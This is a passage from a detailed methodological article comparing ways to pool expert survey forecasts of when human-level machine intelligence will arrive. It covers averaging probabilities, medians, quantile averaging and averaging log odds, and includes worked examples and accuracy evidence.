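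In other fields, analysts settle this with data. The meteorology paper, for example, estimates the weights on its two sources from past forecasts and their outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan's *beta-transformed* pool reshapes the averaged curve by an amount that also has to be estimated from outcomes. HLMI has no outcomes to estimate from. The closest substitute is the narrower milestones in the same surveys, many of which the 2016 respondents expected within ten years. Grace and colleagues suggested in their 2017 paper that these could test individual experts' reliability. Those ten years are now over, but someone's record on forecasts a few years ahead is only weak evidence of how accurate their forecast for the 2060s is.

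### Arguments from axioms

Statisticians have also tried to justify pooling rules by listing conditions a rule should satisfy and proving which rules satisfy them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies the early results. The best-known result in favour of averaging uses two conditions, which *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2013) calls independence and consensus preservation. Independence means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Consensus preservation means that if everyone is certain of an event, the group is certain too. Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, showed in the early 1980s that only a weighted average with fixed weights meets both conditions, provided that there are more than four events and every combination of them is also included.

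Dates easily meet that requirement. Splitting the future into "before 2040", "2040 to 2060" and "after 2060" gives eight events, counting combinations such as "not between 2040 and 2060" and the two trivial events, "some time or never" and "impossible". Anyone who rejects averaging must therefore give up one of the two conditions, and few people would give up consensus preservation.

Independence is easier to question. Dietrich and List defend it partly on democratic grounds, since a group's view of an issue should depend on its members' views of that issue. They concede that this is less persuasive for artificial combinations of events, such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". Their practical reasons still apply to such combinations. A rule that satisfies independence is easier to use, and nobody can change the group's probability for one event by adding another to the list. For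 survey forecasts, independence means that the group's probability for the 2050s ignores what people said about the 2040s. There is a reasonable case for using those answers, because a person who gave the 2040s 99% and a person who gave them nothing may both give the 2050s 1%, even though the first had at most 1% left to assign.

The main rival condition concerns how a group learns. If everyone sees the same new evidence and agrees on how to interpret it, combining their updated opinions should give the same result as updating their combined opinion. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool does this. The logarithmic pool multiplies the individual probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product. The mean of CDFs fails this condition, and the panel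 shows by how much.

If ten years pass without HLMI, a forecaster with an exponential curve expects the same remaining wait as before, so Dan, Eva and Finn still have medians of 10, 30 and 200 years, counted from the new date. The average of their updated curves reaches 50% after 31 years. Conditioning the original averaged curve on those ten years instead gives a median remaining wait of 45 years. The results differ because conditioning the averaged curve treats the forecasts as rival hypotheses, one of which is true. Ten years without HLMI are evidence against Dan's forecast, so his weight falls from 33% to 22% and Finn's rises to 43%. Averaging the updated curves gives each person a weight of one third again. An analyst who moves an old survey's curve forward in time should therefore expect the result to differ from a new survey of the same people, even if they have all been consistent.

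In a third approach, a decision-maker treats the experts' probabilities as evidence and updates by Bayes' theorem. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found that the result is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities and the decision-maker's own when the decision-maker has specified only the mean of the experts' likely answers and imposes a consistency condition. If the experts' judgments are independent given the truth, as with the two clues above, the result is a product formula. So averaging makes most sense for someone who has little idea how the experts' errors are related.

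Gneiting and Ranjan raise a more basic objection. They call a pooling formula coherent if its output is the correct probability given all the forecasts in at least one possible situation where the forecasters differ and each makes ideal use of their own information. No average with positive weights is coherent. They add that this matters less in practice, because real forecasts are hardly ever ideal.

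### Why analysts use it anyway

The practical arguments for the mean of CDFs are probably stronger than the axiomatic ones. Anyone can explain the method in a sentence. It accepts answers of 0% and 100% without adjustment, whereas a single zero breaks rules that multiply probabilities or odds. It also limits each respondent's influence. With the 1,714 usable HLMI answers from 2023 weighted equally, one respondent can move the curve by at most 0.06 percentage points in any year. That limit applies to probabilities, not dates, so a small change can still move a date a long way where the curve is nearly flat.

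The panel's average also has a lower expected squared error than the forecast of a respondent picked by lottery. At 31 years the average is 50%, so its squared error is 0.25 whether or not HLMI has arrived by then. If it has arrived, Dan's squared error is 0.01, Eva's 0.24 and Finn's 0.81, which average 0.35. If it hasn't, their errors again average 0.35. The gap of 0.10 is the variance of their three probabilities, so the average gains most over a random respondent when people disagree most. This holds whether or not anyone is calibrated, but it doesn't mean that the average beats the best respondent or every other pooling rule.

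However, the averaged curve can have a shape that nobody in the group believes. Dan, Eva and Finn all put the 90% year at 3.3 times the median, but on their averaged curve it is 11 times. Averaging also gives nearly the same result whether someone answers 1% or 0.1%, although the odds differ by a factor of ten.

### What the 50% year means

The 50% year is the year in which the respondents' probabilities average 50%. In the panel, it is close to Eva's median only by coincidence. If three respondents had exponential curves with medians of 10, 10 and 1,000 years, the averaged curve would reach 50% after almost 20 years, although two of the three would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10. The average depends on how confident respondents are as well as which side of 50% they are on.

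An average of 50% can come from a group in which everyone says 50%, or from one in which half say 0% and half say 100%. Adamczewski plotted the distribution of individual probabilities in the 2023 data for several future years. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities, and a small group gave high ones that pulled the average up. For 2080 and 2100, there were two big clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The published 50% date, 2116, comes soon after 2100, so most researchers have fairly firm and opposite views about that year.

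The distribution for HLMI is also lopsided, but it never splits into two groups in this way. The 2047 date is therefore closer to an opinion individual researchers hold, though still not very close, since the middle 70% of fixed-years answers for 2043 ranged from 4% to 75%.

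## Taking medians or averages of dates

The mean of CDFs fixes a year and averages the probabilities. An analyst can also fix a probability, find the year in which each respondent's curve reaches it, and take the median or mean of those years. On real survey answers, the median and the mean can be hundreds of thousands of years apart.

Four rules have similar names and sometimes similar results. The *median of point estimates* uses the answers to a single question, such as the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI. The analyst sorts the answers and takes the middle one, with no curve fitting at all. *Quantile averaging* takes every respondent's date for a probability p and averages the dates:

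Q̄(p) = [Q₁(p) + Q₂(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

The arithmetic mean of n dates is their sum divided by n, and the geometric mean is the n-th root of their product. The *median of CDFs* takes, for each year t, the median of the respondents' probabilities F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) that human-level AI will arrive by then. The *median-parameters* method fits a gamma curve to each respondent's forecast, takes the median shape and the median scale separately, and draws a single gamma curve with those two values.

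Quantile averaging is more than a century old. It is also called Vincentization, a name that *Forecast combinations* traces to a 1912 work by Vincent.

### The rules on the panel

Dan, Eva and Finn have medians of 10, 30 and 200 years.

| Rule | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of CDFs | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Median of the three dates | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Arithmetic average of the dates | 12 | 80 | 266 |
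| Geometric average of the dates | 6.0 | 39 | 130 |

The median row is Eva's forecast, because her date is the middle one at every probability. Her probability is also the middle one at every year, so the median of CDFs is her curve too. Taking the median parameters gives the same curve, because all three curves have a shape of 1 and hers has the middle scale. The median methods always give the same result when forecasts differ in only one parameter.

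The arithmetic average puts the 50% date 80 years away. By then Dan is 99.6% sure that HLMI has arrived and Eva is 84% sure. Finn's forecast makes up 200 of the 240 years in the sum, so it largely determines the average. If his median rises from 200 to 400 years, the arithmetic average goes from 80 to 147 and the geometric average from 39 to 49, while the median stays at 30. If he says "never", neither average gives a date, but the median is still 30 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance.

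### Why averages of years break down

Real samples contain people far more extreme than Finn. Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers, in years from the survey, of the 2023 respondents who had the fixed-probabilities format.

| Milestone | Chance | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 5 | 41 |
| HLMI | 50% | 20 | 1,310 |
| HLMI | 90% | 50 | 457,000 |
| FAOL | 10% | 40 | 508,000 |
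| FAOL | 50% | 70 | 784,000 |
| FAOL | 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 |

The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, more than eleven thousand times the median. AI Impacts had replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years, and about 390 people saw this question in this format. Three such answers would produce an average of roughly 770,000 years, so three people probably account for nearly the whole figure. If AI Impacts had used 1,000,000 years instead, the mean would have been about a hundredth as large, so it isn't suitable for publication as a forecast.

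Very large answers can distort the mean even without the placeholder. A single 100,000,000 among the roughly 860 answers for a 50% chance of HLMI would have lifted the mean above 100,000, so the mean of 1,310 must come from smaller numbers that respondents typed themselves. That mean corresponds to the year 3333, compared with 2043 for the median. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 20 people said when AI would have a 90% chance of routinely proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Their median answer was 45 years and their mean was 3,067. One person answered 60,000 years, which alone adds 3,000 years to the mean.

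Means are just as poor a guide to changes of opinion. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Among the 27 who were given the fixed-probabilities format both times, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 453 years to 125, while the median fell only from 47 to 40.

Adamczewski explains that forecast years have a lower limit but no upper one, so a few extremely late dates dominate any arithmetic average. Averaging probabilities avoids this because it limits each person's influence.

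Extremely large answers affect the geometric average much less than the ordinary average. Three entries of 100,000,000 years among 390 raw answers would raise it by only about 12% if the rest centred on 70 years. But a single answer of 0 years makes it zero, and people do give such answers for some of the nearer milestones. When the dates come from fitted curves, the geometric average can also depend heavily on the fit. The gamma distribution fitted to someone who gave 0% at every horizon might have its median at a thousand years or a million. If 15% of a group gave such answers, moving all their medians from a thousand years to a million would multiply the geometric average by 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8. Adamczewski found that the median was the only way of combining years that he could apply to the 2023 data.

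### The median is the same in both directions

He also found that taking the median of the years at each probability gave the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities at each year. He thought this was probably a theorem but had not tried to prove it, and he asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions, which can be proved by a simple counting argument.

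We assume the number of respondents, n, is odd, so the smallest majority is h = (n + 1)/2. As before, Qᵢ(p) is the first year in which respondent i's curve reaches p.

1. Respondent i's curve is at or above p in year t exactly when it first reached p in year t or earlier. In symbols, Fᵢ(t) ≥ p if and only if Qᵢ(p) ≤ t.
2. The middle one of the n probabilities in year t is at least p exactly when h or more of them are.
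3. The middle one of the n dates for p is no later than t exactly when h or more of them are.
4. By step 1, steps 2 and 3 count the same people. The median probability in year t is therefore at least p exactly when the median date for p is no later than t.

So the first year in which the median of the CDFs reaches p is the median of the individual dates for p, which answers Adamczewski's question. On the panel, with p = 50% and t = 30, Dan and Eva are the only people who give at least a 50% chance by year 30, and the only ones whose 50% dates fall within 30 years.

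The proof needs few assumptions about the curves. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, assume in their discussion that every curve rises strictly, because a curve with a flat stretch has no single date for the height of that stretch. Taking the first year at that height removes the ambiguity. If a respondent's curve levels off below p, the date for p is infinitely late and sorts to the end of the list. The count also works with weights, as long as "h or more people" becomes "people with at least half of the total weight" and no group of people has exactly half. It works for other percentiles as well. For example, the curve that a quarter of respondents lie above is the same whether the analyst builds it from probabilities or from dates.

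An even number of respondents creates an exception, because the usual convention is to average the middle two values. Suppose Gia joins the panel with an exponential curve and a median of 60 years, so that the middle two people are now Eva and Gia. Averaging their 50% dates gives 45 years, while averaging their probabilities gives a curve that reaches 50% after 41.7 years. The results differ because averaging dates isn't equivalent to averaging probabilities. An analyst can make them match again by always taking the higher of the middle two probabilities, which corresponds to the earlier of the middle two dates. In a sample of several hundred, the middle two forecasts are usually so similar that the difference is too small to notice, but they may be far apart if the group splits into two camps of equal size.

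The theorem also connects the median of CDFs to the median of point estimates. If every fitted curve goes exactly through its respondent's answers, then the median curve of the fixed-probabilities group passes through that group's median answers, which for HLMI are Ana's 5, 20 and 50 years. The median curve of the fixed-years group likewise passes through Ben's 10%, 30% and 50%. The median curve of the two groups pooled lies between these curves, so it reaches 50% between 20 and 40 years after the survey. The raw medians can't narrow that range, because the result depends on how many respondents' curves from each group lie between the two median curves.

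A median date is also easier to explain. The year in which the median of CDFs reaches 50% is the first year by which at least half of the respondents give the milestone at least a 50% chance of having happened. A date from the mean of CDFs, such as 2047, can't be described this way.

### What the median throws away

The median resists Finn because it ignores how far a forecast is from the middle, but this is also its main weakness. For example, suppose one person is sure that HLMI will arrive before 2040, a second that it will arrive between 2040 and 2060, and a third that it will arrive after 2060. Their probabilities for arrival by 2040 are 100%, 0% and 0%, so the median is 0%. Their probabilities for arrival by 2060 are 100%, 100% and 0%, so the median is 100%. The median curve therefore gives all its probability to 2040–2060, although two of the three people gave that period none. The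 mean of the CDFs gives each period a third.

The median breaks the independence condition that favours averaging, because the group's probability for a period is the difference between two medians, which may come from different people. Calling the resulting curve "the median expert" is therefore slightly misleading. Where the individual curves cross, the median curve follows one respondent for a while and then switches to another, so it may contain bends that nobody intended.

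A second difficulty is that the median can shift sharply when respondents are polarised. Suppose 51 of 101 respondents have exponential curves with medians of 15 years and the other 50 say "never". Thirty years after the survey, the median probability is 75% and the average is 38%. If one person changes to "never", the median falls to zero and the average falls by less than a percentage point. The 2023 answers on FAOL come closest to this case, because the median for 2080 and 2100 depends on which of two opposed clusters is slightly larger. The answers on HLMI don't split this way, so the median is much steadier.

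### Median parameters in the 2019 survey

The median-parameters method fits a curve to each respondent's forecast, then takes the median of each of the curve's two parameters across respondents. Neither parameter means anything to respondents on its own, and the two medians together can describe a curve that none of them would recognise.

| Respondent | Shape | Scale (years) | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
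| Hugo | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Iris | 2 | 50 | 84 |
| Jon | 5 | 20 | 93 |
| Median parameters | 2 | 20 | 34 |

The middle shape is Iris's and the middle scale is Jon's. The resulting curve reaches 50% after 34 years, although Iris and Jon both have medians above 80. The median of CDFs would give Iris's 84. With an odd number of respondents, the combined date always falls between the earliest and latest individual dates. More than half of the respondents have at least the middle shape and more than half have at least the middle scale, so at least one person has both. A gamma's dates get later as either parameter rises, so that person's date is no earlier than the combined one. By the same reasoning, at least one person's date is no later. The guarantee is weak for this group because its medians run from 7 to 93 years.

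Zhang and colleagues nevertheless made this their main method. Their pre-analysis plan had specified the mean of CDFs, which they kept as a robustness check. They switched partly because of evidence that median parameters led to more accurate forecasts, for which they cited Tidwell's work on combining people's continuous distributions. They also said the method was simpler to compute, less sensitive to outliers and less prone to compressing the result towards the centre of the probability scale. The point about compression is sound, since the average of 99% and 60% is less extreme than 99%.

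For the 289 newly contacted researchers who gave forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, the median-parameters curve reached 10% in 2034, 50% in 2060 and 90% in 2107. This curve is a single gamma distribution with a shape of about 2.5 and a scale of about 19 years. It was steeper than the curve from averaging probabilities, but the two reached 50% at nearly the same time. The two methods also gave similar dates for the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities and found a 50% chance by 2061, 45 years after the survey. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the same data with median parameters and got 2058.

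Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the steepness to the gamma family. That can explain why the single gamma differs from their LOESS curve, which assumes no family, but not why it differs from the mean of CDFs, which used the same individual gammas. The second difference more likely comes from the combining step. The mean of CDFs is wider because it includes the disagreement between respondents, which a single gamma with middling parameters leaves out.

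The significance tests compare survey years, not aggregation rules. They are randomisation tests, which measure how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the survey years were arbitrary labels. The largest gap between the 2016 and 2019 curves up to 2080 was 4.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.65. The difference was also not significant among the 49 people who answered in both years, even though their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The headline date moved by two years, from 2058 to 2060, which is less than the three-year difference that the aggregation rule alone produced in the 2016 data, so comparing surveys that used different rules is risky.

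### Three summaries of one 2018 survey

In summer 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. "Narrow" meant many separate systems taken together, and "broad" meant a single algorithm capable of a wide variety of tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports the median of the raw answers, their mean, and the median of CDFs from fitted gamma curves side by side, all in years.

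| Scenario | 50% chance: raw median | raw mean | median of CDFs | 90% chance: raw median | raw mean | median of CDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 22 | 12 | 28.5 | 75 | 28 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 184 | 49 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 32.5 | 61 | 33 | 60 | 146 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 50 | 78 | 50 | 99 | 175 | 97 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 50 | 106 | 56 | 100 | 219 | 99 |

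The two medians agree closely, as the theorem implies they should. Everyone in this survey used the fixed-probabilities format, so any gap between the medians comes from imperfect gamma fits or from averaging the middle values. The largest gap is six and a half years, for the hardest scenario.

The means are between 1.6 and 2.6 times the medians in the columns for a 50% chance, even though Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already discarded every answer above 5,000 years as equivalent to "never". The means are also inconsistent with each other. On average, respondents put a 90% chance of automating 99% of tasks 175 years away, but a 90% chance of automating 90% of tasks 184 years away, although the first milestone can't come before the second. This is probably because the two averages cover different people. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave an answer above 5,000 years for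 the 99% scenario and were excluded from that average, compared with six for the 90% scenario. The average for the harder milestone therefore left out some people whose very late answers still counted towards the average for the easier one.

A median can include infinitely late answers, so these exclusions were unnecessary and it would have been better to keep the sceptics. Counting 15 of the 164 answers as infinitely late would move the median only to about the 55th percentile of the remaining answers. Excluding the sceptics limits the median to people who expect the milestone within 5,000 years, and so makes it too early.

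### How narrow an average of dates is

Despite the failures above, statisticians have studied quantile averaging because it has some attractive properties in fields without extreme answers. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging quantiles gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always with a lower variance.

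Quantile averaging, like the mean of CDFs, can be described as a lottery. The analyst draws one random probability p, reads off each respondent's date for that p, and averages the dates, whereas the mean of CDFs picks one respondent at random and draws a date from that person's curve. Both lotteries have the same long-run average, 115 years for this panel. But each draw in quantile averaging combines everyone's dates, so Finn's disagreement with Dan doesn't add to the spread. The variance is about 13,300, compared with 43,570 for the mean of CDFs and 28,445 for the average of the three individual variances.

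Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proved that averaging quantiles never gives a larger variance than averaging CDFs. He also notes that moving the experts' curves closer together or further apart doesn't change the variance of the quantile average. Suppose two forecasters give normal distributions for the arrival of HLMI, one centred on 2030 and the other on 2080, each with a standard deviation of two years. Their quantile average is a normal distribution centred on 2055 with the same standard deviation. It puts nearly all the probability on dates that both forecasters consider practically impossible. Averaging the CDFs would give a distribution with two separate peaks, near 2030 and 2080.

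The median of CDFs is less extreme. According to the abstract of the 2013 paper on medians, the median is better calibrated than the mean of CDFs when the experts are independent and well calibrated. It is also sharper if those experts report curves of the same type that differ only in position and width.

### What the accuracy evidence shows

A narrower curve is better if averaging the probabilities gives one that is too spread out, but worse if that curve is already too narrow. Results differ between fields. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both rules on forecasts of US output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and their results favoured averaging quantiles. According to *Forecast combinations*, Busetti (2017) also found that averaging quantiles did better than both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. For electricity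 prices, Taylor and Meng cite two studies that favour averaging probabilities and one that favours averaging quantiles. For wave heights, the two rules were about equally accurate.

Cooke's evidence comes from expert judgment, which is closer to a survey of AI researchers. He analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts had assessed quantities in their own field, including 580 whose true values the analysts knew. For each study he tested whether the true values fell within the different parts of the combined distribution as often as they should. The test rejected quantile averaging at the 5% level in 28 studies and at the 0.1% level in 15. It rejected the equal-weight mean of CDFs at the 5% level in two studies and at the 0.1% level in one. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed individually at the 5% level, so most were poor judges of their own uncertainty. Quantile averaging carries their overconfidence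 into the combined distribution, while averaging probabilities offsets it because disagreement between experts widens the distribution.

Economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters repeatedly predict the same few quantities and learn how accurate they were. The experts in Cooke's studies answered one-off questionnaires without such practice, as do AI researchers asked about HLMI. If this explains the different results, Cooke's studies are the better guide to AI timelines, and they are evidence against averaging dates. But this explanation is a guess, and Cooke's experts were still assessing quantities with known values, whereas the date of HLMI is unknown.

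Cooke notes that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' forecasts of the epidemic in the United States, adopted quantile averaging. Convenience probably played a part. Taylor and Meng's Covid data consist only of quantiles, which can be averaged directly, whereas averaging probabilities requires an analyst to fill in the rest of every curve first. Cooke accepts that quantile averaging is easier but still warns against it. Weekly death counts are also much easier to work with than the date of HLMI, because no team can answer "never" and anyone can check the forecasts within weeks.

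Scores on past forecasts would let an analyst choose the averaging rule from data. Taylor and Meng propose averaging the forecasters' cumulative distribution functions (CDFs) along a slanted line, where an angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives averaging of probabilities. They recommend choosing the angle that has scored best on past forecasts. They also extended the 2013 result by proving that the median of the CDFs is the same at every angle. For a single event decades away there are no past scores, so the choice of angle would be arbitrary.

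Zhang and colleagues ran the nearest thing to a test on AI forecasts. They used the median-parameters curves from 2016 to predict how many of the survey's narrower milestones AI would reach by 1 January 2022. The curves implied 3.92 milestones (95% interval 1 to 7), and AI reached two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65 (interval 0 to 4), and AI reached one. The forecasts were compatible with events, but the intervals were so wide that forecasts from almost any reasonable aggregation rule would have been too. The test is even weaker evidence about the tails of a curve for HLMI, where the rules differ most.

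### Medians of individual answers, and asking "whether" before "when"

Many surveys avoid the choice between curves by publishing the median of people's own answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise two earlier examples. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012, collected 170 responses and reported a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. In Walsh's survey, the median was 2065 for one group of experts, 2061 for another and 2039 for readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI system. These dates are easy to reproduce, but they depend on who is in the sample. More than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's responses came from two groups with a particular interest in artificial general intelligence, and those groups gave the earliest dates.

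Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" and capped other answers at 5,000 years. Another way to allow for doubt is to ask for the chance q that the milestone will arrive before some cut-off, such as 2100, and then for the year by which it is 50% likely, assuming it arrives before the cut-off. Respondents then don't have to invent a date for an event they don't expect. The two answers together describe the curve F(t) = q × G(t), where G is the respondent's curve assuming the milestone arrives before the cut-off.

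The second answer is easy to misread on its own. The panel's forecasts, counted from 2023 with a cut-off at 2100, would look like this.

| | Chance before 2100 | 50% year, if before 2100 | 50% year without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 99.5% | 2033 | 2033 |
| Eva | 83% | 2046 | 2053 |
| Finn | 23% | 2059 | 2223 |

Finn's median moves from 2223 to 2059 because the condition excludes every future in which the wait is as long as he expects. This makes Dan, Eva and Finn appear to disagree by 26 years instead of 190. The median conditional date, 2046, is also not a date by which the group gives HLMI an even chance. Eva gives it a 42% chance by 2046, which is half of the 83% chance she gives the condition. Anyone who quotes a conditional date should quote the first answer with it.

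The analyst should also combine each person's two answers before taking a median. Suppose three respondents give chances of 95%, 60% and 30% that HLMI will arrive before 2100, and chances of 60%, 20% and 70% that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. Multiplying each person's two answers gives 57%, 12% and 21%, with a median of 21%. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions instead gives 60% of 60%, or 36%, because it pairs the second person's estimate of whether HLMI will arrive before 2100 with the first person's estimate of how soon.

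## Averaging odds and handling answers near 0% and 100%

Many forecasters prefer to average odds instead of probabilities, so that an answer of 0.1% has a clearly stronger effect than one of 1%. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1, 10% means 1/9 and 99% means 99. The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the respondents' odds and takes the n-th root:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), with oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

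The pooled probability is O / (1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so researchers often call this method the mean of log odds.

Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two forecasts, 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1/99 and 1/9, the square root of their product is about 1/30, and the pooled probability is 3.2%. The ordinary average is 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops from 1% to 0.1%, the odds average falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%.

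Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't work, because the results for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. In an example from the forum thread *Aggregating forecasts*, two people give rain an 80% and a 99% chance. The geometric mean of these is 89.0%, and the geometric mean of their chances of no rain, 20% and 1%, is 4.5%. The two results add up to 93.5%. Dividing each by that total gives 95.2% for rain, the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

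### The odds average on the panel

Dan, Eva and Finn have median forecasts of 10, 30 and 200 years. For each year, the analyst averages their odds that human-level AI will have arrived by then, just as the mean of CDFs averages their probabilities.

| Rule | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of CDFs | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7 | 32 | 85 |

Dan puts the probability of HLMI within 100 years at 99.9%, Eva at 90% and Finn at 29%. Their odds are 1,023, 9.1 and 0.41, which have a geometric mean of 15.7, or a probability of 94%. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 73%.

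The further a forecast is from 50% in log odds, the more it affects the odds average. Finn's 29% is fairly close to even odds, so it does little to offset Dan's near-certainty, and the pooled curve reaches 90% even before Eva's does. In the first few years, Finn's probabilities are the ones close to 0%, and they keep the pooled curve low. The pooled curve is therefore much narrower, with almost the same 50% year.

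### Why many forecasters prefer it

Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance may know something that rules out most of the ways it could happen, while someone who gives it 10% may just be unsure. Averaging their probabilities gives a result that depends almost entirely on the less informed forecast.

A more formal argument is that the combined forecast should be the same whether people update on new evidence before or after the analyst combines their forecasts, a condition that only Genest's logarithmic pool satisfies. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the event. If everyone agrees that the ratio is 10, everyone's odds rise tenfold and so does their geometric mean. Forecasts of 1% and 10% therefore pool to 25% after the update, in either order. With ordinary averaging, the result is 31% if the two people update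 first and 37% if the analyst combines their forecasts first.

For dates, this argument is weaker than it looks, because Genest's theorem doesn't support averaging the odds of CDFs. Ten years without HLMI count heavily against HLMI by 2050 if you hold Dan's views and only slightly if you hold Finn's, so the panel doesn't agree on a likelihood ratio. The median remaining wait is 32 years if all three update before the analyst averages their odds year by year, but 29 years if the analyst averages first and then updates the pooled curve. To satisfy the condition for dates, the analyst has to multiply the probability densities (the slopes of the curves) instead of the odds. For this panel, that gives an exponential curve with a median of 22 years in either order.

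*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) ties the choice of pooling rule to the score used to judge forecasts. Suppose two experts say 10% and 50%, and the analyst's fallback is to copy one of them at random. Under squared error, the ordinary average, 30%, beats the fallback's expected score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, just as the panel's average beat a randomly chosen respondent. Under the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the odds average, 25%, beats it by 0.11 in both cases. Under each score, no other answer guarantees a bigger improvement. This gives analysts a reason to average odds if they care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% rather than rounding both to zero.

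### Objections to averaging odds

In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Alex Mennen argues against averaging odds, mainly because the combined probabilities of mutually exclusive events may not add up correctly. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. By symmetry each event should get a third, but averaging the odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

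Averaging the odds at each point on the curves avoids the missing 2.5%, because everyone's odds rise with time and the result is a valid CDF. But the method is still inconsistent about the chance of arrival within a period. The pooled curve gives a 43% chance that HLMI arrives between 10 and 40 years from now, while averaging the three people's odds for that period gives 27%. Averaging probabilities gives 31% both ways.

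Mennen also points out that log odds have no limits, so one unreliable person can move the average as far as they like. A reply to his post gives a case that favours averaging odds. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten. The average probability is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain, while averaging the odds gives about one in 20 million. Another reply gives a case where averaging odds does worse. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence, and nine of them say one in 100 million because the sequence is long. The tenth has looked it up, found that it occurs in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says one in ten. The ten estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

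Adamczewski's position is similar. He finds the rule's sensitivity to extreme forecasts appealing in theory, but thinks the rule is advisable only if those forecasts should be taken at face value. He worries that they may be overconfident.

### Tests on questions with known answers

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula averages log odds and then *extremizes* the result, raising the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1 to push the probability away from 50%. It beat several widely used rules. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who recommended averaging odds as a default in 2021, notes that the plain odds average also beat the mean and the median of the probabilities in their data. He also cites a 1978 experiment by David Seaver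 in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and averaging odds did about as well as averaging probabilities. The individual probabilities in that experiment stayed between 5% and 95%, where the two averages hardly differ.

A commenter on Sevilla's post, Simon M, then compared the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. Sevilla repeated the comparison with 899 questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared error. Lower scores are better.

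| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized (d = 1.60) | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (d = 1.55) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Answering 36% every time | 0.230 | 0.652 |

The odds average scores best among the plain rules, but Mennen objected that it always gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and so looks good whenever forecasters are too cautious. The table largely supports his objection, since the gap in log score shrinks from 0.022 to 0.005 when both averages use their best power d. Simon M adds that Metaculus forecasters were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. On a more recent set of 330 questions, the Brier scores were 0.090 for the odds average, 0.091 for the median and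 0.094 for the mean of probabilities.

Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice between averages. Without that weight, the Brier score of the mean of probabilities worsens from 0.122 to 0.138. A survey that asks each person once has no updated forecasts to weight.

These tests also leave out answers of 0% and 100%, the difficulty that matters most for a survey. Every forecast in Simon M's calculation came from a scale that ran from 1% to 99%.

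### Why one zero decides the survey result

The odds of 0% are zero, and the formula multiplies everyone's odds together. If one of the 1,714 people with usable HLMI answers in 2023 gives a year 0% and nobody gives it 100%, the pooled probability for that year is 0%, whatever the other answers are. A single 100% with no zeros makes it 100%, and if both occur the formula is undefined.

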